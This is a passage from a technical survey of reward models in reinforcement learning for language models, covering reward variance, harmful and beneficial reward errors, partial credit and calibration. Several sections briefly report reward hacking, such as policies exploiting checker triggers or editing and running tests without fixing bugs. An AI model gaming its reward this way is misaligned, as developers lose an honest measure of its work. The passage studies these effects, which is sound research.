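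The best reward model therefore also depends on the starting policy. Take two good outputs, y\* and z\*. Reward model R gives 1 to y\* and −1 to everything else, and reward model Q does the same for z\*. A policy that often writes y\* and almost never writes z\* improves within a fixed time under R but can take arbitrarily long under Q. Q is the better teacher for a policy that often writes z\* and almost never writes y\*. Razin and colleagues give all these policies the same average ground-truth reward at the start, so the difference can't come from some policies starting out better.

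### An example with four outputs

Suppose a policy can write four outputs to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Output | Probability | Ground truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 0.149 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1 |
| D | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Model 1 orders all six pairs correctly. Model 2 swaps A with B and C with D, so it orders only four correctly. But Model 1 has a reward variance of about 0.001, and about 95% of that comes from D, which the policy produces once in a thousand samples. Model 2 has a variance of about 0.104 because it clearly separates C, a fairly common output, from the two weaker outputs, A and B.

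For a tabular policy with no KL penalty, the ground-truth reward initially rises at the rate

sum over y of π(y)² · A_proxy(y) · A_truth(y)

where the two advantages come from the proxy and the ground truth. The probability appears twice. Training adjusts an output's number in proportion to how often the policy writes that output, and the adjustment then changes the average ground-truth reward in proportion to the same probability. The average ground-truth reward is 0.1504, and the average scores are 0.0070 for Model 1 and 0.2599 for Model 2. Putting these into the formula gives a rate of about 0.0005 with Model 1 and 0.0090 with Model 2, so the less accurate reward model starts about 19 times faster. Most of its lead comes from C, which contributes 0.0074 with Model 2 and 0.0001 with Model 1. Model 2's mistake about A and B costs it 0.0012. Its mistake about C and D costs almost nothing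 at this stage, because the policy hardly ever writes D.

Over a long enough run, training with Model 1 would produce the better policy. The policy that maximises Model 1's score always outputs D, which has a ground-truth reward of 1, while the policy that maximises Model 2's score always outputs C, which has a ground-truth reward of 0.6. A real run would probably stop long before this difference appeared.

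A different starting policy reverses the result. If the four probabilities are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30, Model 1 has the higher variance, at 0.208 against 0.157, and the higher initial rate, at 0.059 against 0.045. Neither reward model has changed, but this policy produces D often enough for Model 1's one large gap to raise its variance above the other model's.

The rate given by the formula is at most the standard deviation of the proxy multiplied by the standard deviation of the ground truth. The proxy's variance therefore limits how fast the policy can improve, but how close it comes to that limit depends on how well the proxy agrees with the ground truth. If proxy and ground truth disagree badly enough, the rate is negative. If everything the policy writes is equally good, no reward model can produce a quick gain.

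### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues used six reward models in their main experiment, with ArmoRM as the ground truth and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. Five differed in the share of training prompts whose output pairs came from the starting policy instead of UltraFeedback. The sixth was the squeezed version of ArmoRM. They multiplied its scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, so different outputs for each of those prompts received almost the same score.

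| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
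| ArmoRM (the ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparing reward models' variances means little without a common scale. Razin and colleagues sampled ten outputs for each of 500 prompts and rescaled each reward model's scores on all 5,000 outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each model's total variance is then 1, and the figures in the table are roughly the share that comes from differences between outputs for the same prompt. The rest, about three quarters for ArmoRM, comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect training because it subtracts each prompt's average score.

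They trained the policy with RLOO, sampling two outputs per prompt, and did three runs with each reward model. The flattened ArmoRM raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned proxy raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage was temporary. In longer runs, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and could even fall. With accurate reward models, the policy also tended to reach a given ground-truth reward with less KL divergence from its starting point.

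After one epoch, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward. For accuracy the correlation was negative, at −0.28 on-policy and −0.51 off-policy. The average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94, as the four-output example would suggest. (An epoch here covers only half of the prompts, so these figures describe a very early stage of training.)

The correlations cover only six reward models, one of which, a flattened ArmoRM, Razin and colleagues built to have low variance. With so few models, the true value behind the 0.83 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Across the other five, which were trained, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation above 0.99, so those five can't show which of the two helps the policy. Only the flattened ArmoRM separates variance from accuracy, and including it also makes accuracy's correlation negative.

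Razin and colleagues ran four variations of the experiment, all with a smaller Pythia model of about one billion parameters. The link between variance and ground-truth gain was much weaker in all four.

| Setting | Variance alone | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, another ground-truth model | 0.39 | 0.73 |
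| Pythia-1B, another normalisation | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.29 |

In the last setting, the starting policy had already learned from the same data as the reward models. The five trained reward models had nearly equal variances there, between 0.685 and 0.755, and Razin and colleagues reasonably argue that such small differences can't predict much. Still, 0.83 is the highest of five results, and the combined measure was more reliable than variance alone.

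Variance predicted the gain in proxy reward much more consistently than the gain in ground-truth reward, with a correlation of 0.98 in the main experiment and 0.66 to 0.94 in the others. Part of this is probably because the proxy gain is measured in units of the reward model's overall spread. If two policies both improve from an average answer to one that is one standard deviation above average for its prompt, the policy whose reward model has more variance within prompts shows the larger proxy gain. The ground-truth gain is a fairer test because its units are the same for every reward model.

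### Public reward models

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, with one to three billion parameters, against four public reward models that scored between 65.4 and 90.9 on RewardBench. The lowest scorer, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training against it always produced the largest increase in the reward being optimised. It never produced the largest gain in ground-truth reward, and for four of the six policies it produced the smallest. Its on-policy accuracy was 64% to 68%, compared with 70% to 76% for the other three.

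| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B: variance | RM-Gemma-2B: ground-truth gain | Best gain, and its reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.549 | 0.108 | 0.176 (GRM-Gemma-2-2B) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.540 | 0.094 | 0.167 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.644 | 0.274 | 0.320 (RM-Tulu-V2-8B) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.552 | 0.243 | 0.272 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.101 | 0.124 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |
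| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.320 | 0.094 | 0.099 (GRM-Llama-3.2-3B) |

The best reward model does change with the policy, as the theorem allows, although some of the gaps are within the error margins. On Pythia-1B, for example, the runner-up reached 0.173. Variance did little to identify the best reward model. Even with the inaccurate RM-Gemma-2B left out, the reward model with the highest variance gave the largest ground-truth gain for only three of the six policies, while a random choice among three would be right for two on average. Variance seems most useful for spotting a reward model that is nearly flat on a policy's outputs, and it is much less useful for predicting which will teach best among public reward models that all separate the outputs reasonably well.

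### Variance from rescaling and noise

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred but adds no information. It has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty, and Adam largely cancels the change in the learning rate. Razin and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, scaling up the rewards did not alter the trends. They suspect that when variance is low, sampling noise dominates the estimated gradient, so scaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. They suggest that sampling more outputs per prompt might make more sophisticated scaling useful, or that developers could train reward models to give larger margins, but they leave open how best to raise the variance.

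Noise also increases variance. A reward model that scored outputs at random could have any variance and would give the policy no useful signal. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. Performance did not change with RLOO or REBEL, a related algorithm. They attribute unexpected changes under PPO and GRPO to those algorithms' clipping and normalisation, which can bias the update. A change in performance under PPO or GRPO therefore does not prove that the reward contained any information.

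A reward model's consistent biases don't average out over many samples as random noise does. If it always scores answers with bullet points higher, that bias adds to the reward variance and produces a strong gradient, so the policy learns to write bullet points. The high variance of RM-Gemma-2B may have come partly from such biases, though Razin and colleagues did not examine what it was rewarding.

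Ideally, then, a developer would measure only the variance that reflects repeatable differences in quality. *p1* (2026) does something similar for system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's question. It splits the variance of the reward into noise from sampling responses and true differences between system prompts, and finds that only the true differences track how much training improves the reward. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the noise was larger than the true differences. Training on the whole 2024 set didn't help, but training on a single question with enough variance between system prompts did. A similar split should work for generative reward models, whose score for the same output can change from one call to the next. Scoring each output twice would show how much of the variance is noise. Errors that repeat on every call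 would show up only in a comparison with the ground truth.

### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels the scale of the scores (apart from a small constant that some implementations add to the denominator). This undermines the simple argument about variance, because a reward model with tiny but correct margins doesn't necessarily slow training.

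In the four-output example, the normalisation can reverse the result. If a large group of samples happens not to contain D, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the initial rate of ground-truth gain about 0.059 with Model 1 and 0.028 with Model 2, so the policy now improves about twice as fast with the perfectly accurate reward model. This relies on Model 1's gaps of 0.01 being exact. If its scores also contained random errors of 0.05, GRPO would magnify those too, and the correct ordering would mostly disappear. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also notes that dividing by the standard deviation biases the advantage estimates, whereas RLOO's estimates are unbiased.

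Razin and colleagues give two answers to the objection about normalisation, but neither fully settles it. For one, they reran a set of experiments after dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of its average within-prompt variance, so that all the reward models started with the same average variance. The variance before rescaling still had a correlation of 0.94 with the proxy gain, but only 0.28 with the ground-truth gain. This method uses one divisor for all prompts, so the flattened ArmoRM still had almost no variance on half of them, whereas GRPO normalises each prompt separately and would have scaled those prompts up to the same variance as the rest.

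The published GRPO runs used three of the starting policies and the four public reward models. Training with RM-Gemma-2B again raised the reward model's own score the most but didn't give the largest ground-truth gain. These runs apparently also used two outputs per prompt, and in a group of two, normalisation turns any difference in scores into one positive and one negative advantage of fixed size, so larger margins can't have caused RM-Gemma-2B's lead. The runs don't include the decisive test, which would be to train with GRPO on the flattened ArmoRM. If normalisation within the group cancels the effect of low variance, the policy should learn about as fast as it does with ArmoRM itself.

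Normalisation can't help when all the scores in a group are equal, because the standard deviation is then zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting every advantage in such a group to zero. With verifiable rewards, which are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scores are equal whenever the policy gets all of its attempts right or all of them wrong. If it solves a problem 5% of the time and makes eight attempts, about two thirds of its groups will contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem half the time, fewer than 1% of its groups will have equal scores. *SCOPE-RL* therefore measures the share of prompts on which the reward varies between attempts.

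Learned reward models rarely give two different outputs exactly the same score, so under GRPO nearly every group produces an update, even when all its answers are equally good and the scores differ only by error.

### Choosing prompts by their variance

Since variance depends on the policy and the prompt as well as the reward model, developers can also raise it by choosing different prompts. *MMR1* (2025) does this for models that reason about images as well as text, favouring prompts with varied outcomes and diverse chains of reasoning. It complements the theorems about slow training with one showing that, for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *MMR1* also extends the analysis to GRPO. However, the improvement is in the reward used for training, so with a learned reward model the theorem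 doesn't rule out a policy that gets better only at exploiting the reward model's errors.

Selecting prompts for high reward variance is safest when a rule can check the answers. High variance then means that the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on a prompt, and it has the most to learn from such prompts. With a learned reward model, high variance may also mean that the model's scores for that prompt are erratic. A developer who kept only the highest-variance prompts could end up training on those where the reward model is least reliable, so it makes sense to check its accuracy on them first.

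## Which reward errors do harm, and which do not

A reward model makes an error when the proxy reward it gives an output differs from the output's ground-truth reward. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues classify these errors by their effect on how fast policy-gradient training raises the ground-truth reward. An error is *harmful* if it slows or reverses the rise, *benign* if it makes almost no difference, and *beneficial* if it makes the ground-truth reward rise faster than training on the ground truth itself would. Beneficial errors are possible because of the way policy gradient moves probability between outputs.

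### Which outputs gain probability

A policy gives each output a raw number, its *logit*, and the output's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Shang and colleagues study a simplified policy, the *linear softmax policy*, for a single prompt. Each output y has a fixed list of features φ(y), and its logit is the dot product of those features with the policy's weights. Training changes only the weights, and the logit of y then changes at the rate

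π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + sum over other outputs z of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here ‖φ(y)‖ is the length of y's feature list, treated as a vector, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is a dot product, which is positive when the two outputs are similar. The first term is the output's own contribution, its probability times its advantage. The sum is the effect of the other outputs, because training that favours z also favours outputs that share its features. If the outputs share no features and all the vectors have length 1, the rate is π(y) · A(y).

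If the reward model scores an output below the policy's average at the start, the output's advantage is negative, and its own contribution to the gradient lowers its probability. With exact gradients and small steps, the average proxy reward never falls, so the advantage stays negative. If the average is 0, it hardly matters whether a poor answer gets −0.5 or −1, because the policy drops it either way. But scoring the best output below average does harm, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

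Errors on very unlikely outputs are also mostly benign, because an output's own push is proportional to its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy and the ground truth disagree only about unlikely outputs, training on either gives nearly the same policy up to a time T. The combined starting probability of those outputs must be at most

2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

where ε is the largest difference allowed between the two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs, Δ is the largest error in a score, and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The exponential makes this very strict. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the limit is about one in two million for T = 1. For T = 20, roughly what the faster run in the simulation below needs, it is about 10^−89. The result explains why errors on rare outputs matter little early on, but it promises nothing about a long run, in which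 a rare output with the highest score can eventually take over.

Random noise is another mostly benign error. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise with an average of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient correct on average and adds only variance, which shrinks as the policy samples more. Real policies can tolerate a lot of noise, but not all do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one of them, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

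### How a mediocre answer can stall training

Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible outputs to show how a reward error can be beneficial. The true reward is 1 for the best output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre output starts with a probability of 0.5 and the best one with 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. They trained the policy once on the true rewards and once on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1. If the best output starts at 0.05, the initial rates are as follows.

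| Output | Probability | Advantage, true rewards | Logit rate, true rewards | Advantage, with the error | Logit rate, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.15 | −0.1 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the best output has the largest advantage, but the mediocre one is ten times as likely, so the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast. The best output's probability falls because its logit rises more slowly than the average logit. According to the equations, after 10 units of training time the policy produces the mediocre output 93% of the time and the best one 1.5% of the time. Almost every output it produces then has an advantage close to zero, so the policy barely changes. The best output's probability falls to a minimum of about 0.02% and takes tens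 of thousands of time units to reach 95%.

With the error, only the best output has a positive advantage, and its probability reaches 95% after about 20 units. We would not have expected this from the previous section's account of reward variance, because the initial variance is 0.82 with the true rewards and only 0.19 with the error. With the true rewards, the variance collapses later, as the policy settles on the mediocre output.

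Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. If its starting probability is p, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the true rewards and no faster than p^(−1) with the error. The proof therefore guarantees only that the ratio between the two times grows slowly as p shrinks. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the theorem applies only if the best output starts with a probability below about one in a million and the three bad ones have a combined probability between 4% and 8%. The simulation starts far outside those limits and stalls anyway, so the effect seems more general than the theorem.

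The error helps only because the policy sometimes produces the best output. A real policy learns from samples, and if none of them is better than the mediocre output, scoring that output low leaves the policy with no higher reward to move towards.

### Overscoring a bad answer

The best-known harmful error is to score a bad output above the best one. Training then moves the policy towards the bad output and keeps it there. The simulation shows that a smaller error can also do harm. In this example, the policy initially writes one output half the time, and the reward model gives that output 0.8 when its ground-truth reward is −1. The best output still has the highest score, so the policy would eventually write it if trained for long enough. But after 10 units of training, the average proxy reward has risen from 0 to 0.70, while the average ground-truth reward has fallen from −0.90 to −0.97.

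This error may not lower ranking accuracy at all. If the overscored output's true reward is just above that of the other bad outputs, at −0.99 for instance, the reward model orders every pair correctly and gets only the size of the gap wrong.

An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, comes close to an independent test of the logit equation. They trained policies on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a trigger. The damage depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because its advantage was too small. These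 results support the equation's account of harmful errors, but not the claim that some errors are beneficial.

### When the outputs resemble each other

In the simulation above, the best and mediocre outputs are unrelated. Shang and colleagues also ran it with related outputs, keeping the probabilities at 0.05 and 0.5 but giving the best output a feature vector of length 1.5. Under the true rewards, the initial logit rates then depend on the dot product between the two outputs' features.

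| Dot product | Best output's logit rate | Mediocre output's logit rate |
|---|---|---|
| −1.06 | −0.31 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 1.06 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

When the mediocre output and the best output have similar features, learning the mediocre one also makes the best one more likely, and the policy gets past the mediocre output without a long stall. When their features point in opposite directions, every step towards the mediocre output makes the best one less likely. Shang and colleagues prove that some starting policies then never reach the best output, even though some weights would produce it almost every time.

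Similarity can also turn a beneficial error into a harmful one. If the mediocre output is similar enough to the best one, giving it a low score also makes the policy less likely to produce the best one, and the policy never gets close to the highest reward. A proof with one missing step probably shares a lot with a complete proof, so giving it a low score could do harm. The policy is more likely to get stuck on a vague answer that avoids the question, so a low score is more likely to help there. But nobody can determine the relevant similarities from the text alone, and in a real language model they change during training.

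### What a one-prompt theory leaves out

The assumption of exact gradients seems to be the theory's least important simplification, because Shang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the five-output simulation with sampled gradients. The restriction to one prompt is more serious, because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so errors on different prompts can cancel out or add up.

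*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies rewards based on a policy's own majority vote, which is sometimes wrong. It argues that a wrong label matters only when errors across a batch push the weights in a shared direction, and it finds that they mostly don't. The gradient measurements cover five language models from two families, but the training runs use only one model, with two runs per reward. Over the nine steps measured, the errors accumulated slightly faster than they would by chance. If the argument holds for learned reward models, an isolated error may do less damage than the one-prompt theory predicts, and a small bias that recurs on every prompt, such as a preference for long answers, could do more.

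The training algorithm also affects how much damage an error does. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else to train models that read both images and text. After RLOO, 67% to 68% of outputs counted as reward hacking, compared with 48% to 53% after GRPO. Yao and colleagues think GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. They cite Shang and colleagues' classification but do not test it.

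### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classification to change how ranking accuracy counts mistakes. The ground-truth reward is usually unknown, so nobody can sort every error into its proper class. But a developer can check whether the reward model scores a rejected output below the policy's average, in which case training is unlikely to favour that output. *Harm-aware accuracy* forgives those mistakes. It is the share of test examples for which

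highest score among the rejected outputs < max( score of the preferred output, V̄(x) )

where V̄(x) is the average proxy reward of the policy's own outputs to the prompt, which Shang and colleagues estimated from ten samples. Plain accuracy uses the same formula without V̄(x). Suppose that average is 0.5 for the following pairs.

| Preferred output | Rejected output | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
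|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | correct | correct |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | correct | correct |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | wrong | forgiven |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | wrong | wrong |

Plain accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. The error that the harm-aware formula does not penalise may even help if the preferred output is a mediocre answer that the policy often writes. However, if the preferred output is the best answer available, its low score does harm, and the formula still does not penalise the error.

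To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with RLOO against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. They took prompts from UltraFeedback and again used ArmoRM to simulate the ground truth. They compared each reward model's accuracy with the gain in ground-truth reward. The table gives Spearman correlations calculated from their published, rounded scores. It also shows how much of the largest possible gain a developer would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

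| Policy | Correlation, plain | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, plain | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy picks the best reward model for both Llama policies but does worse than plain accuracy for OLMo. Shang and colleagues report that it usually predicts better than plain accuracy, including with another dataset, another ground-truth model, and a GPT model as the judge. They acknowledge that the correlations stay below 0.4 and are sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation would need to be about 0.56 to make chance an unlikely explanation, and none comes close. For Qwen, ten of the 13 reward models have the same accuracy by both measures.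 Qwen is a base model, not fine-tuned to answer questions, so its own outputs presumably score poorly and almost no error falls below their average.

Neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the harm that internlm2-1_8b-reward did to Llama-3.2-1B. Training with it lowered Llama's ground-truth reward by 1.945, while every other reward model raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. The GPT judge preferred the trained model to the original in fewer than 1% of comparisons. Yet internlm2-1_8b-reward ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, more than seven of the other reward models did, and its harm-aware accuracy with Llama was 85.0%, in the middle of the range. It also gave OLMo a larger gain than any other reward model did.

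Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to write, since errors on unlikely outputs should do little harm. This did not reliably help, and they conclude that such errors are not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly. This was a weak test, because the weights used each output's average probability per token, which hides most of the difference in likelihood between whole outputs. If one 200-token answer is a million times less likely than another, its factor in the weight is only about 7% smaller.

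### Partial credit for partly correct answers

The stall at mediocre outputs is also relevant to rewards that a rule can check. When a task has several requirements, developers can reward only answers that meet all of them, or give partial credit. Since the goal is a fully correct answer, partial credit gives a mediocre score to an output that deserves zero.

Shang and colleagues tested both designs on 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, adding the same two instructions to each. In one dataset, the instructions were to start the response with a verb and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, sampling 96 outputs per prompt. The partial reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the binary reward gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

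When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When the starting policy was about equally likely to follow either instruction, both reward designs tended to work. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

The logit equation suggests why. Suppose the policy follows only the easy instruction in 50% of its outputs, both instructions in 1%, and neither in the rest. With partial credit, the average reward is 0.26. Probability times advantage is then 0.12 for the half-correct outputs and 0.0074 for the fully correct ones, so the logit for half-correct outputs rises about 16 times as fast. With the binary reward, only fully correct outputs have a positive advantage.

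But the policy can learn from the binary reward only once it produces a fully correct answer by chance. In this example, 38% of groups of 96 outputs would contain no such answer and so teach the policy nothing. If the success rate were 0.1%, 91% of groups would teach it nothing. In the Qwen experiment, the policy learned both instructions in only about half of the runs with the binary reward, and neither in the rest. A developer who could do only one run might reasonably prefer partial credit, because the policy would be nearly certain to learn something.

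Shang and colleagues found some pairs where the policy quickly learned both instructions from partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. The binary reward also succeeded with one such pair but failed with another. Partial credit's success fits the way GRPO normalises rewards. Once the policy always follows the easy instruction, partial credit gives each response 0.5 or 1, which GRPO converts to the same advantages as 0 and 1. From then on, partial credit teaches the hard instruction as well as the binary reward does, provided some sampled responses still follow it.

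Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. A binary reward gave whole groups of attempts zero, so the developers added points for editing files, running tests and producing a list of changes. The scores then differed within groups and training could proceed, but the policy learned to edit and test more without fixing the bugs. In code generation, *Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that giving credit for each test a program passes has a built-in bias that misdirects training, and corrects for it by weighting the tests to account for differences in difficulty.

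*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) designs partial credit so that the same policies maximise both the partial credit and the reward for the final result. This prevents training from favouring the wrong policy in the end, but training can still stall before it reaches the right one. That happened in the five-output simulation, where the policy got stuck even though the true rewards had the right maximum. Changing the reward during training may work better. Shang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the starting policy almost never produced a fully correct answer. Starting with partial credit and then switching to a binary reward beat using the binary reward throughout.

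## Margins and calibration: what the size of a score difference does

A margin of the wrong size can harm policy training even when the reward model orders every pair correctly, as the overscored bad answer in the five-output simulation showed. Ranking accuracy does not measure such errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each margin corresponds to a predicted rate at which annotators will prefer one output to the other, so developers can look for these errors by comparing the predicted rates with real votes.

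### What a margin predicts

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the Bradley-Terry model by giving each output a hidden positive strength, whose logarithm is the output's score. The odds that one output is preferred to another are the ratio of their strengths, so the margin between their scores is the logarithm of those odds. A margin of 2 means odds of 7.4 to 1, or a preference 88% of the time. A margin of 4 means odds of 55 to 1, or 98%. Raising the margin from 0 to 2 increases the preference rate from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 1.6 percentage points. A policy trained on raw scores gains the same reward from either increase.

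A reward model is *calibrated* if these percentages match how often annotators choose the higher-scoring output. To check, researchers convert the margins on a set of test pairs into predicted probabilities, group pairs with similar predictions into bins, and compare each bin's average prediction with the annotators' actual rate. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs.

| Pairs in the bin | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Gap |
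|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 300 | 97% | 81% | 16 points |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) · |observed frequency − average prediction|

In the example it is 8.6 points. The *Brier score*, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the annotator chose that output and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 97% has a squared error of 0.0009 when it is right and 0.94 when it is wrong.

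Preference datasets usually list the preferred output first, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin unless the calculation corrects for this order. *RewardUQ* (2026) corrects for it by adding a flipped copy of each pair with the opposite label. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which applies both measures to reward models outside language, has only labels of 1, so its plots of observed against predicted frequency cover only half the range.

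Calibration error and the Brier score can give very different results for the same reward model. A model that gives every output the same score predicts 50% for every pair. If the data include each pair in both orders, the observed frequency is also 50%, so the calibration error is zero, although a policy would learn nothing from the model. Its Brier score is a poor 0.25, because the Brier score also depends on how well the predictions separate clear cases from close ones.

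In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the reward models on RewardBench 2. They applied a softmax to the scores of the four candidate answers to get each answer's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, where they suggest one small slip can ruin an answer.

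This link may be partly arithmetic. If a reward model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy (77.1% minus 68.5% in the example above). If two such models are equally confident, the more accurate one therefore has the lower calibration error. Thies and colleagues leave open whether better calibration improves the trained policy.

### Constants that differ between prompts

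Calibration depends only on margins. A Bradley-Terry reward model can therefore add an arbitrary constant C(x) to every score on prompt x without affecting its calibration, and the constant can differ between prompts.

The per-prompt constant usually cancels in training too. RLOO and GRPO remove it along with the prompt's average score, Z(x) absorbs it in the formula for the best policy, and best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. With PPO, the constant cancels only as far as the critic has learned to predict it. Until then, every answer to a prompt with a high constant scores higher than the critic predicts, which adds noise unrelated to answer quality to the policy update.

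The constants do matter once a developer puts the scores through a curve or compares them with a fixed threshold. Suppose two answers to one prompt score 6 and 4, and two answers to another score −2 and −4. Both margins are 2. If the developer replaces each score r with log σ(r), the first margin shrinks to 0.016 and the second only to 1.89. The policy then has about 120 times as much to gain on the second prompt, only because of an arbitrary constant. Methods that reshape scores therefore first *centre* them by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

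### How margin errors change the best policy

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's odds between two outputs by exp(margin / β), so an error of e in the margin multiplies the odds by a further exp(e / β). If the scores are calibrated and β is 1, exp(margin / β) equals the odds that annotators prefer one output to the other.

Suppose annotators prefer one answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1, but the reward model gives a margin of 2. The reward model orders the pair correctly, but with β = 1 the best policy favours the preferred answer 2.7 times too strongly. With β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000.

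An error that scales every margin by the same factor is easy to repair. If the reward model doubles every margin, doubling β gives exactly the policy that correct margins would have given. Uneven errors are harder to repair. If the reward model doubles the margins that come from good formatting but gets the ones for factual accuracy right, no value of β corrects both, and the policy will lose some accuracy in exchange for better formatting.

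### Same ranking, different winner

The size of the margins also determines which of two policies counts as better. Suppose one policy's outputs score 0 or 10 with equal probability, while another's always score 4. The first policy has the higher average score, 5 against 4.

Suppose we subtract the score of a reference answer from each score and take the log-sigmoid, log σ(r − r_ref). This function always increases with r, so 10 still beats 4 and 4 still beats 0. Ranking accuracy therefore stays the same, but the averages change. The table also shows the plain sigmoid, σ(r − r_ref), which is the predicted chance that the answer beats the reference.

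| Reference score | Log-sigmoid: 0 or 10 | Log-sigmoid: always 4 | Sigmoid: 0 or 10 | Sigmoid: always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.35 | −0.02 | 0.750 | 0.982 |
| 4 | −2.01 | −0.69 | 0.508 | 0.500 |
| 10 | −5.35 | −6.00 | 0.250 | 0.002 |

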